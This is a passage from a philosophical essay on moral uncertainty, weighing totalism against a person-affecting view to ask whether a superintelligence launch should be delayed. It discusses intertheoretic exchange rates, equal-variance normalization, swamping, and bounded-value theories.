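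A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Living people would then keep their 40 expected years but lose the chance of 1,400. A totalist would welcome the ban in the running example, because humanity would avoid all risk from AI and, if we ignore other dangers, the future would be just as large without superintelligence. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss to living people would more than triple and the expected gain to future people would nearly double, so the break-even credence would rise to about 1%.

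If the pause instead makes the launch more dangerous, speed is better for both the far future and people alive today. Suppose the same one-year pause lowers the risk by half a percentage point if it goes well and raises it by the same amount if it backfires. With a 40% chance of backfiring, the break-even credence in totalism is 3.3%. It rises to 6.7% with a 45% chance and to 34% with a 49% chance. If the chance is 50% or more, no credence in totalism is high enough to favour the pause.

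## Is there a right exchange rate between the two theories?

The break-even credence of 0.53% for a one-year delay assumes that a living person's life-year has the same value on totalism and the person-affecting view. If it is worth s times as much on the person-affecting view, someone with a 10% credence in totalism should wait a year only if s is below about 21. With a 50% credence, the limit is about 187.

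Neither theory determines s, because multiplying all of a theory's values by a million changes none of its rankings or ratios. Someone could therefore know everything a theory implies about what to do and still not know how its units compare with another theory's.

### The sceptics' case

Some philosophers conclude that no such comparison is possible. MacAskill and colleagues list James Hudson and Edward Gracely among them, along with John Broome, who thinks comparisons are almost always impossible.

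The most general argument for scepticism starts from what it means for two differences in value to be equal. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and B above C. On the natural reading, B lies exactly halfway between A and C if getting B for certain is as good as an even chance of A or C. Choices between gambles can fix all the ratios within a theory in this way, but they never involve a second theory, so they can't fix how large a difference in one theory is compared with a difference in another. Similarly, if two maps have no scale, we can see on each that one road is twice as long as another, but we can't work out from them which country is larger.

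Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem and distinguishes it from the Reference Problem, which arises when theories measure different things, such as welfare and rights. Totalism and the person-affecting view both measure well-being, so the Scale Problem is the more serious one here.

Sceptics also point to cases in which every scale seems to give absurd results. In an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total well-being counts as much as a unit of average well-being, the rule favours the policy as long as totalism has more than about a 1 in 12 billion chance of being true. Hedden argues that changing the scale doesn't help, because averagism will then swamp totalism for smaller population increases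 and totalism will still swamp averagism for larger ones.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that people compare moral views all the time. For example, we understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. A sceptic could explain Laura's case without a common scale, by saying that stealing has only moved down her ranking of actions, but rankings alone can't explain why Sophie's caution about eating chicken seems sensible. If the argument about units were sound, it would rule out even these comparisons.

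These examples make it hard to believe that comparison is never possible, but they don't establish an exchange rate. Scepticism about comparison doesn't help people who want to launch now, either. If the two stakes are incomparable, maximizing expected choiceworthiness doesn't favour or oppose delay, and we need another method. But the philosopher Gustafsson argues that several methods that avoid comparisons can recommend a series of choices that has lower expected moral value than an alternative on every theory the person finds at all credible.

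### Does shared content fix the rate?

Common-ground scaling sets the rate at 1 because both theories value benefits to living people. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli proposed general versions of this idea. In Sepielli's version, we look for three options A, B and C such that the gap in value between A and B, divided by the gap between B and C, is the same on both theories. We then assume that the gap between A and B is equally large on both.

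MacAskill and colleagues show that this can give contradictory rates. Their example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who have had less. Suppose a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16, and we can save one or both, giving each girl we save nine more years. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so the theories agree on the ratio between the two gains. Each rescue is worth 9 units on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 unit on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units.

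If Annie and Betty are 64 instead, the ratio is still the same on both theories. But each rescue is now worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism, so a prioritarian unit is worth about 17 utilitarian ones. Sepielli gave up his proposal because of this objection.

The objection doesn't affect the exchange rate between totalism and the simple person-affecting view, because every point on which they agree gives the same rate. It does apply if the person-affecting view gives extra years less weight for people who already expect many. On Bostrom's curve for this effect, a year is worth about 2.5 times as much to someone who expects 40 more years as to someone who expects 1,400. The rate could therefore vary by a factor of about 2.5, which is small compared with the factor of about 180 between the two stakes in the running example.

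Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, bases comparisons on the content of theories rather than on matching ratios. If two theories both value beauty, for example, we should normally assume that they give equally strong reasons to promote it. MacAskill and colleagues test this with three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on all three theories, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that anyone who believes all this must have an explanation for why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes we should have beliefs about such comparisons at all, which the sceptic denies.

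They still find it intuitively obvious that the exchange rate between totalism and a view that counts only existing people is 1, which makes 1 a sensible starting point. But the two theories would agree about every ratio whatever the rate was, so their agreement can't show that the rate is 1.

### Stronger versions of the same theory

MacAskill and colleagues think it makes sense to suppose that someone who counts only existing people could value each of them far more than a totalist does. They call one theory an amplified version of another if both give the same ratios between differences in value, but every difference is larger on the first.

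In one of their examples, a woman believes that her family's welfare matters more than strangers' because her relationship with her family gives it additional value. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might decide that family ties add no value, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she should be "a brother to all", so strangers matter more than she thought. Either way she becomes a utilitarian and makes the same choices, but everyone's welfare is worth more on the second view. It might be fitting for her to feel disappointed in the first case and newly connected to strangers in the second.

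A living person's life-year could be worth more on a person-affecting view than on totalism, for a similar reason. Someone might think that living people's welfare matters for its own sake, as a totalist does, and also that living people have claims on us that merely possible people can't have. They would then have two reasons to protect that life-year instead of one.

To explain what makes one theory stronger than another, MacAskill and colleagues compare value with mass. They imagine a world exactly like ours except that everything is twice as massive. Every comparison between objects comes out the same in both worlds. If the two worlds still differ, an object's mass must be a property of the object itself and not just a relation to other objects. They suggest that options have choiceworthiness in the same way. If so, every theory can be placed on a universal scale that doesn't depend on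 any particular theory.

This answers the argument about arbitrary units, but only for those who accept that such properties exist. MacAskill and colleagues think that anyone who believes in moral facts should readily accept this. A sceptic can deny it without contradiction, and even its defenders say that anyone with some credence in the rival account of value may be unable to compare some theories.

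On the universal-scale account, "totalism" and "the person-affecting view" each name a family of theories, one for each possible strength. Asking for the right exchange rate then means asking how we should divide our credence among those theories.

### How much credence do the strong versions deserve?

A little credence in a very strong person-affecting view can reverse the swamping. Suppose someone has 10% credence in totalism and the rest in the person-affecting view at an exchange rate of 1. Under the rule, they should wait a year. If they move 1 part in 56,000 of their total credence to a version of the person-affecting view that is a million times stronger, waiting and launching now come out about equal. If they move more than that, they should launch now.

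It would be circular to reject the strong version just because it would let living people swamp the future, or to choose a high rate because a rate of 1 lets the future swamp living people. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the second mistake with the first atomic test. The physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad.

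Someone's reason for holding the theory is a better guide to the exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues recommend changing one's beliefs no more than new arguments require. A former totalist who now thinks that creating happy people has no value in itself has no reason to revise the value of helping the living, so most of their credence should go to a rate of 1. Someone who thinks that living people have special claims has a reason to favor a higher rate. But one additional reason of ordinary strength might double or triple the value of a life-year, and it is hard to think of one that would multiply it by a million. MacAskill and colleagues likewise find it clearly implausible that a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times as much on prioritarianism as on utilitarianism.

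Totalism can also have stronger versions. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel have argued that utilitarianism gives people too little value because it doesn't recognize their rights. MacAskill and colleagues reply that one version of utilitarianism gives everyone a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved, which makes people as valuable as Kamm and Nagel want. A totalist could similarly hold that future people will have the same claims as living people. If we give a millionfold version of totalism the same 1 in 56,000 credence as the millionfold person-affecting view, the case for delay is again about 180 times as strong as the case against. A person-affecting theorist might refuse to treat the two views alike, arguing that only people who exist can have claims.

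There is also a limit that favours neither side. If someone's credence halves each time a theory's strength doubles, every version adds the same amount to the expected stake, and the total over infinitely many versions is infinite. For the rule to give an answer, credence must fall faster than strength rises, but this requirement doesn't determine how much faster.

These considerations support a rate of 1 or a small multiple of it, but they can't show that the millionfold version deserves a credence below 1 in 56,000. Critics of swamping dislike the rule because it can make a choice depend on a theory one thinks almost certainly false, and using the millionfold version to justify an immediate launch would do the same. Anyone who thinks such tiny credences should not decide matters is left with the moderate rates, which still favour a one-year delay in the running example at a 10% credence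 in totalism.

### The two-envelopes problem

When we are uncertain about the exchange rate, averaging the possible rates can give contradictory answers. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives an example in which we can spare either one human or two elephants some pain. We give 50% probability to a theory that counts every animal equally, and 50% to one that counts an elephant a quarter as much as a human because it has fewer neurons. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so we should help the elephants. But if helping the two elephants is worth 1, helping the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so we should help the human.

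The name comes from an old puzzle about two envelopes of money, in which a similar calculation always seems to favour swapping your envelope for the other.

Suppose one person-affecting unit is worth either 1 or 1,000,000 totalist units, with equal probability. If we keep the totalist unit fixed, a person-affecting unit is worth 500,000.5 totalist units on average. If we keep the person-affecting unit fixed, a totalist unit is worth either 1 or 0.000001 person-affecting units, which averages about 0.5. The table shows the choice between launching now and waiting a year, for a 10% credence in totalism.

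| Unit kept fixed | Weighted stake for delay | Weighted stake for launching now | Better option | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalist | 3.5 × 10¹² | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ | Launch now | 99.96% |
| Person-affecting | 1.7 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | Wait a year | 1.1% |

The same uncertainty gives opposite advice. With the totalist unit fixed, the possibility that the rate is a million makes the person-affecting stake enormous. With the person-affecting unit fixed, the same possibility only makes the totalist stake negligible, while the possibility that the rate is 1 leaves it at full size. (Averaging the logarithms of the rates would give 1,000 in both directions, but that isn't how one calculates expected choiceworthiness.)

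When the uncertainty is purely factual, we can average over the possibilities because they share a unit. For example, we might know that the value we care about is the number of neurons firing in certain parts of the brain, but not have counted them in elephants yet. Every possible answer is then a number of firing neurons. Reducing Suffering holds that different moral theories share no such unit.

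On the universal-scale account, the two rows of the table describe different beliefs. In the first row, totalism has one known strength, and the person-affecting view has two possible strengths, one a million times the other. This fits someone who suspects that living people have enormously strong claims. In the second row, the person-affecting view has one known strength, but totalism might be a million times weaker. This fits someone who suspects that totalism turns people into mere containers for well-being, and so makes each of them matter far less. A person who says only that the rate is "1 or a million" hasn't said enough for us to apply the rule.

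*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes using human experience as the fixed unit when comparing humans with other animals, so that the uncertainty is about how much other animals resemble us. The reason is that we know how bad suffering is from our own experience, and we don't think it any less bad when we learn how many neurons produce it. If we apply the same reasoning to totalism and the person-affecting view, a year of our own lives looks like the natural unit, which would bring the rate back to 1.

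The argument is weaker here because the two theories can agree on every fact about what a year of life is like and still differ about why it matters. Even according to the post, the problem returns between different kinds of human good. If we think an unpleasant feeling is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a frustrated preference, then whichever one we hold fixed, the other seems to matter 1.25 times as much on average.

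### Rates that depend on the person choosing

Makins avoids comparing the theories by averaging strengths of desire instead of the value each theory gives an option (its choiceworthiness). For each theory, he asks how much the person choosing would desire the option if they supposed that the theory was true. Since all the desires belong to one person, they are already on one scale.

Suppose someone has a 10% credence in totalism and a 90% credence in the person-affecting view. Assuming totalism is true, they prefer the one-year delay, but assuming the person-affecting view is true, they prefer to launch now. On Makins's rule, they should wait only if their preference for delay is more than nine times as strong as their preference for launching now. If it is five times as strong, they should launch now, even though the totalist stake is 187 times the person-affecting one at an exchange rate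 of 1. A future with a billion times as many people need not change this, because the strength of their preference need not grow in proportion to the number of people.

Under Makins's rule, swamping still happens to people whose desires are extreme enough, but he sees nothing wrong with their acting on such desires. He is describing instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to one's ends, which doesn't require anyone to care about morality to any particular degree. A person who would be only slightly moved by totalism if it were true may deserve moral criticism without being irrational.

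Some philosophers hold that a moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it. Makins replies that this is compatible with his view as long as other motives can outweigh the moral one. If moral judgements always overrode other motives, swamping would return, though he thinks anyone who believes they do should find swamping less objectionable. The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that we can compare a desire under one supposition with a desire under another. Makins answers that we compare probabilities under different suppositions without difficulty.

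The proposal works less well for people who want to do whatever is morally best. They would want their desires to reflect how much is at stake on each theory, so they would still need to know the exchange rate. A government deciding for eight billion people has a similar problem, since it can't justify a launch date by saying that its ministers wouldn't care much about future people even if totalism were true.

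The philosopher Stefan Riedener ties comparisons between moral theories to what an uncertain person should do rather than to what they want. On his constructivist account, there are no facts about how theories compare apart from facts about morally uncertain agents, and the comparisons are the outcome of ideal deliberation. Ross made a related suggestion, but MacAskill and colleagues object that the stakes explain what a person should do, not the other way round. Suppose Kate has a 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her money to people in extreme poverty. They think she should give, but only because so much more is at stake on Singer's view than on the common-sense alternative. A constructivist can reply that there is no prior fact about the stakes for her deliberation to discover.

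If Riedener is right, a small credence in totalism doesn't have to swamp the person-affecting view. Suppose ideal deliberation concludes that someone should launch now if their credence in totalism is 10%, but wait a year if it is 50%. The exchange rate must then be between about 21 and 187. But expected choiceworthiness requires the same rate in every choice. If 10²⁴ people could live in the future instead of 7 × 10¹³, delay would be favoured by more than a billion to one at a 10% credence, even with a rate of 187. Launching now at that credence would be justified only if the rate were about 300 billion, and the same rate would apply to every smaller choice between living and future people.

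## What happens when both theories get equal say?

Someone who thinks that totalism and the person-affecting view have no true exchange rate still has to choose a launch date. One approach is to rescale them so that theories with equal credence have equal influence on the choice. In the running example, this raises the break-even credence for a one-year delay from 0.53% to about 41%, but the new figure depends heavily on which other options we include when we set the scale.

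### The best and the worst option

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a simple rule of this kind in his book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). His principle of equity among moral theories treats the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Each option's new score on a theory is

(value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

so every theory's scores run from 0 to 1. The rule leaves out any theory on which all the options are equally good, since that would mean dividing by zero. It works like an election in which voters give each candidate a score from 0 to 10, and Lockhart defended it in similar terms. A fair election counts all votes equally however strongly the voters feel, and he wanted fair competition among moral theories too.

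Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, raises four objections to this rule. How two options rank can depend on which other options are available. The rule can assign inconsistent values. It can lead someone to a worse course of action than another they could have taken. It is also arbitrary, since we could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier made the same objection to an analogous rule for comparing people's preferences.

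MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which the rule doesn't even give theories equal influence. Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong and nearly everything else is fine. The rest goes to a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is saving 10 billion lives and the worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If we match the theories' best and worst across all possible options, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie would have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million. The absolutist theory has so much influence because it rates almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale, while the utilitarian theory rates almost every option near the middle.

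### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively recommend a different rule. It equalizes the theories' variance, the average squared distance of an option's value from the theory's mean. An option's new score is

(value − mean value) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. We then maximize expected choiceworthiness with the new scores. Unlike Lockhart's rule, this one takes account of every option's value, so Sophie's absolutist theory gets a much shorter scale.

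They give two arguments that equal variance is what equal say amounts to. A theory that values all options equally can't affect a decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by how far it is from such indifference. With n options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The nearest indifferent theory gives every option the mean value, and the distance to it is

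√((v₁ − mean)² + … + (vₙ − mean)²) = √n × standard deviation

Since √n is the same for every theory, theories are equally far from indifference exactly when their standard deviations are equal.

This assumes ordinary straight-line distance, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that other kinds are possible. One leads back to Lockhart's rule, and another leads to equalizing the average distance from the median.

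Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about how someone will divide their credence among the theories, and we slightly raise their credence in one of them. Equal say could mean that this change improves the resulting decision, measured on that theory's own scale, by the same expected amount whichever theory we pick. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that only giving the theories equal variance achieves this.

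Roughly, a little extra credence in a theory tips the choice between two options with a probability proportional to the gap between their values on that theory. When it does, the outcome improves by that same gap on the theory's scale. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, which averages twice the variance across pairs of options. If we counted only the chance of tipping the choice, we would have to equalize the average gap instead of the variance.

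Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count the size of the gain as well, which is reasonable but not required. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with all three, their joint search for a principled rule had "in a certain sense" failed.

The choice of rule makes little difference for the three launch dates. With three options, equalizing the range, the average distance from the median or the average gap between pairs always gives the same result, and equalizing the variance gives only a slightly different one here.

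### Two options: the more probable theory wins

Suppose our only options are to launch now or wait a year. The person-affecting view favours launching now, and totalism favours waiting by about 187 times as much. With two options, the mean value under each theory lies halfway between them, and the standard deviation is half the gap. The option a theory favours therefore scores +1 and the other scores −1, however large the gap.

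| | Person-affecting view | Totalism |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +1 | −1 |
| Wait 1 year | −1 | +1 |

If c is the credence in totalism, waiting scores 2c − 1 and launching now scores 1 − 2c, so waiting is better if and only if c is above 50%. Lockhart's rule, which uses scores of 0 and 1, gives the same answer. Whenever two theories disagree about a choice between two options, both rules select the option favored by the theory we find more probable, as My Favorite Theory does.

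Greaves and Ord note that a rule giving both theories equal say is an exception among ways of comparing theories, because it never allows more to be at stake on one theory than on another. This prevents swamping, but it also rules out caution about a serious moral risk. Someone who thinks an act is 49% likely to be monstrous and 51% likely to be very slightly better than the alternative would have to do it.

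### Three launch dates

When a 20-year delay is also an option, the size of the gaps matters again, because we can compare the gaps within each theory. The table gives each date's value in life-years, relative to launching now, and its score under equal variance. All three dates have equal weight.

| Launch | Person-affecting value | Score | Totalist value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.79 |
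| After 1 year | −1.86 × 10¹¹ | +0.65 | +3.48 × 10¹³ | −0.62 |
| After 20 years | −3.40 × 10¹² | −1.41 | +4.46 × 10¹⁴ | +1.41 |
| *Mean* | −1.20 × 10¹² | | +1.60 × 10¹⁴ | |
| *Standard deviation* | 1.56 × 10¹² | | 2.02 × 10¹⁴ | |

Waiting a year instead of launching now costs 0.119 on the person-affecting view and gains 0.172 on totalism. The two balance when

c = 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.172) = 41%

The same calculation gives a threshold of 50.4% for extending the delay from one year to 20. Launching now is therefore best if credence in totalism is below 41%, a one-year delay is best between 41% and about 50%, and a 20-year delay is best above that. With a life-year as the common unit, the thresholds were 0.53% and 0.78%. Lockhart's rule gives 41.2% and 50.6%.

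| Credence in totalism | Now | After 1 year | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **+0.61** | +0.52 | −1.13 |
| 45% | +0.07 | **+0.08** | −0.14 |
| 60% | −0.17 | −0.11 | **+0.28** |

When both theories get equal say, someone with a 10% credence in totalism should launch immediately, rather than wait 20 years as they should when a life-year is the common unit. The size of the future hardly matters. If 10²⁴ people could live in the future instead of 7 × 10¹³, every totalist value in the table would be over ten billion times as large, but so would the standard deviation, and the thresholds would still be 41% and 50%. The large-population argument for swamping doesn't apply here because it depends on an exchange rate that stays fixed as the future grows.

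We can also describe equal variance as a choice of exchange rate between the two theories. Dividing one standard deviation by the other shows that a living person's life-year must be worth about 130 times as much on the person-affecting view as on totalism. In the two-option case, the rate is 187. Both figures depend only on the options being compared, not on any reason that defenders of either theory have given for valuing human life.

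### Options that nobody chooses

Someone with a 45% credence in totalism who can only launch now or wait a year should launch now, because totalism has less than half of their credence. If a 20-year delay is also available, they should wait a year instead, even though the 20-year delay ranks last of the three options.

This happens because adding the 20-year option lengthens both scales, but not equally. The one-year delay now lowers the value on the person-affecting view by 5.5% of the gap between the best and worst dates, and raises it on totalism by 7.8%. Both figures were 100% before the 20-year option was added.

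Other additions have larger effects. The next table adds a fourth option to the three launch dates, either a permanent ban on superintelligence or a launch that is certain to kill everyone. As before, we assume that humanity's future would be just as large under the ban and would face no other dangers.

| Options available | Launch now below | Wait 1 year between | Advice at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
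| Now, 1 year | 50% | | Now |
| Now, 1 year, 20 years | 41% | 41% and 50% | 1 year |
| The three dates and a permanent ban | 28% | 28% and 36% | 20 years |
| The three dates and certain extinction | 79% | 79% and 84% | Now |

Both theories rank the launch that kills everyone last. But the loss is so large on totalism that the three real launch dates end up close together on the totalist scale, so totalism has little effect on the choice among them. The dates stay much further apart on the person-affecting view. Including a catastrophic option that both theories reject therefore makes it harder to justify a delay that would lower the risk of catastrophe.

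The rule includes no test for which foolish acts count as options. One could exclude certain extinction on the grounds that it isn't a real option, but a developer who can launch carefully can also launch recklessly.

MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious this problem is. Voting theorists worry about such effects partly because voters can exploit them by misstating their preferences. That can't happen with theories, and a person who misrepresents a theory deceives only herself. This is a good answer for one person thinking alone, but in a government, the officials who draw up the list of options may have moral views of their own. An official who wants a one-year delay could get it by adding a 20-year delay to the list.

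The rule can also lead to cyclical choices. Suppose someone divides their credence equally among three theories. From best to worst, the first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. When only two options are available, the rule selects the one preferred by the theories that hold most of the credence, so it selects A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method that rescales theories separately for each choice produces such cycles. Philosophers often object that a person with cyclical preferences would pay for a series of exchanges that left them with what they started with and less money. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this objection and cite recent work by Arif Ahmed against it.

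*Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that any rescaling of this kind makes the choice depend on rejected options, unless it always follows a single theory or sometimes selects an option that is worse than a particular alternative according to every theory.

### Setting the scale once

We could instead set the scale once, using all the choices a person might face, and keep it for every decision. The 20-year option would then be just one of many that affect the scale, whether or not it was available in a given decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this version. It also lets some decisions matter more on one theory than on another. For example, lying to a friend might matter a great deal to a Kantian and little to a utilitarian.

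MacAskill and colleagues lean the other way, though Ord and MacAskill co-wrote both works. They point out that we can roughly judge how good the available options are, but have almost no idea where an option ranks among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit this difficulty, but answer that they are describing what makes a decision correct, and that finding a rule people can apply is a separate project.

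To average over all possible options, we need a measure, which gives each set of options a weight, with a total weight of 1 for all the options. Even with a short list, counting each option once can give odd results. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. If we describe one option as two, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, although nothing morally important has changed. A measure solves this by dividing the original option's weight between the two new ones.

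The running example has the same problem, since we could list 7,300 possible launch days instead of three dates. It makes little difference here, because the exchange rate is still about 130 if every day in the 20 years has equal weight.

But we have no equally simple way to weigh launch dates against everything else a person or government might do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest setting the scale with the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign before having any evidence. A scale based on their current probabilities would change with each decision and each new fact, so people could knowingly make a choice that they would regret as soon as they had made it.

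### How swamping can return

Greaves and Ord write that giving both theories equal say makes overpowering considerably harder but not impossible. Whether it occurs depends on the rule, the set of options and the measure. They omit the calculations because they consider them messy, but a simplified version of the running example shows how overpowering can happen.

Let q be the prior probability of having to choose among the three launch dates. Otherwise, the decision-maker faces choices that affect only people alive today, so the two theories agree about them. Suppose that the outcomes of those choices are as widely spread, in life-years, as the three launch dates are on the person-affecting view. The expected variance on totalism is then an average of a small variance from the ordinary choices and a huge one from the launch. Equalizing the two theories' expected variances gives an exchange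 rate of

s = √(1 − q + 130²q)

| Prior probability of the launch choice | Exchange rate | Break-even credence for a 1-year delay | The same with 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 41% | 41% |
| 1 in 10 | 41 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.54% | 0.07% |

If the launch choice seemed very unlikely in advance, totalism's scale will suit ordinary choices. If the launch choice then comes up, the totalist stake is enormous on that scale, and a credence of 1% or less in totalism may be enough to favour delay. Totalism can therefore have equal influence on average over all possible choices and still have overwhelming influence on the one people actually face.

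The effect depends on a generous assumption about ordinary choices, since few other decisions matter as much to living people as a chance of another 1,400 years of life. If the outcomes of the other choices are only a hundredth as widely spread, the break-even credence at a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 goes back up from 2.2% to 40%, because the launch choice then accounts for most of the variance on the person-affecting view too.

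Swamping can also work in the opposite direction, with the possibility of a much larger future weakening the case for protecting the one actually at stake. Suppose the prior includes a one-in-a-million chance of facing the same launch choice with 10²⁴ future people at stake. In every other choice, the outcomes are as widely spread as in the table above, and both theories agree about them. The rare case then accounts for almost all of the totalist variance, and the exchange rate rises to nearly two billion. If the decision-maker then faces the ordinary launch choice, with its 7 × 10¹³ future people, they should launch now unless their credence in totalism is above 99.9999%.

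Totalism sets no limit to how good an outcome can be, so Lockhart's rule has no best possible option to match and can't set a scale. MacAskill and colleagues consider it an advantage of equal variance that it can often handle such theories. But the variance is finite only if very large values are sufficiently improbable. For example, if the probability of a value above x falls in proportion to 1/x², the variance is infinite, and dividing by it would leave totalism with no influence on any choice.

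Once the measure has fixed an exchange rate between the theories, the earlier argument about large populations applies again. Greaves and Ord therefore think that equal variance does not avoid their version of the Repugnant Conclusion, which concerns arbitrarily large populations. They consider it an open question whether real choices about extinction involve enough people for the argument to apply.

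### Does equal say ignore the stakes?

Sepielli (2006) objected earlier, in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, that Lockhart's equal treatment of theories is implausible because theories can have different amounts at stake in the same situation. Theories, unlike people, also have no claim to fair treatment.

MacAskill and colleagues largely agree. They defend equal variance only for theories that can't be compared at all. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on another, equal variance can't be faulted for ignoring it. Any other scale would favour one theory for no reason. For instance, if we match the scales of averagism and totalism in a world with one inhabitant, totalism outweighs averagism in almost every real decision about population. If we match them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, averagism outweighs totalism instead.

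They don't think equal variance suits these two theories, because they find it obvious that a year of a living person's life has the same value on both. Under equal variance, someone who switched from the person-affecting view to totalism would have to conclude, implausibly, that a year of their neighbour's life matters only 1/130 as much as they had thought.

Equal say can look even stranger when someone also has some credence in a third theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who isn't sure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value. He is certain that if both do, a particular accomplishment is worth twice as much as a particular pleasure. Lockhart's rule would make him treat the two as equally valuable whenever he compares the theory that only pleasure matters with the theory that only accomplishment does. Similarly, someone might have some credence in a view on which a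 future life-year counts a tenth as much as a present one. That view compares the interests of living and future people, but equal variance doesn't use that comparison.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave room for a bolder use of the rule. Even if the true stakes are comparable, we might rescale them so that a theory with a tiny credence and huge stakes can't decide everything. In the launch case, though, this would deprive totalism of most of its influence even at a credence of 10% or 40%. Those credences aren't tiny, and a worry about extreme cases doesn't justify so general a remedy.

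A sceptic about comparing value across theories can reject the appeal to a common scale, but faces a further problem. If successful superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, each living person would lose about 19 days from a one-year delay, instead of 23 years. Even the sceptic must accept that this is a far smaller loss, because both figures belong to the same theory. Yet if the only options are to launch now and to wait a year, then under equal say someone with a 51% credence in the person-affecting view should launch now in both cases, accepting an extra half a percentage point of extinction risk even to save everyone just 19 days.

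Small changes in the evidence can also change the rule's result abruptly. In the running example, if a year's delay lowered the risk by 2.1 percentage points, each living person would lose about 1.4 years, but if it lowered the risk by 2.3 points, they would gain about 1.3 years. With two options, this difference moves the person-affecting view's entire weight from launching now to waiting.

A sceptic therefore can't justify rescaling the theories separately for each choice by replying that there is no information to lose. That method also discards what each theory implies about how much one choice matters compared with another, which the sceptic has no reason to doubt. Setting the scale once would preserve this information, so it suits a sceptic better. But it requires a prior over every choice the sceptic might have faced, and in the examples above, different priors put the break-even credence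 for a one-year delay anywhere from about half a percent to almost 100%.

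## Does capping the value of the future prevent swamping?

Rescaling reduces totalism's influence on the choice but keeps its view that twice as many happy people are twice as good. A theory can instead limit how much good future people can add. The value at stake in humanity's survival then can't keep growing with the size of the future population, so Greaves and Ord's proof that a large enough population decides the choice no longer applies.

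### Caps, curves and variable value

The simplest limit is a hard cap. If n is the number of future life-years and K is the cap, the future is worth

min(n, K)

Every future life-year counts in full until the total reaches K, and later ones add nothing. A smoothly bounded function avoids the sudden stop:

K(1 − e^(−n/K))

The earliest life-years count almost in full, and each later one counts for slightly less than the one before. When n equals K, the future has 63% of the greatest possible value, and one more life-year counts for 37% of a full one.

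Apart from swamping, the main reason to believe in such a limit is that unlimited value causes problems in choices under risk. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximizes expected value and had just played would swap any winnings for another ticket. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that similar gambles arise for many theories besides expected value theory. These gambles don't arise if value has an upper limit.

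Variable-value views have a different purpose. With N as the number of people who ever live, the value of an outcome is

average well-being × g(N)

where g rises with N, but more and more slowly, and never passes a ceiling. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed the idea because many of us think that extra people add more value to a small population than to a large one. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later discussed a version called Theory X′.

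These views also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If G is the ceiling of g, a population whose lives are barely worth living, at level ε, can never be worth more than εG, however large it is. The smoothly bounded function doesn't avoid the conclusion, because it still assigns a higher value to a larger total. It ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as totalism does and differs only in how it ranks gambles.

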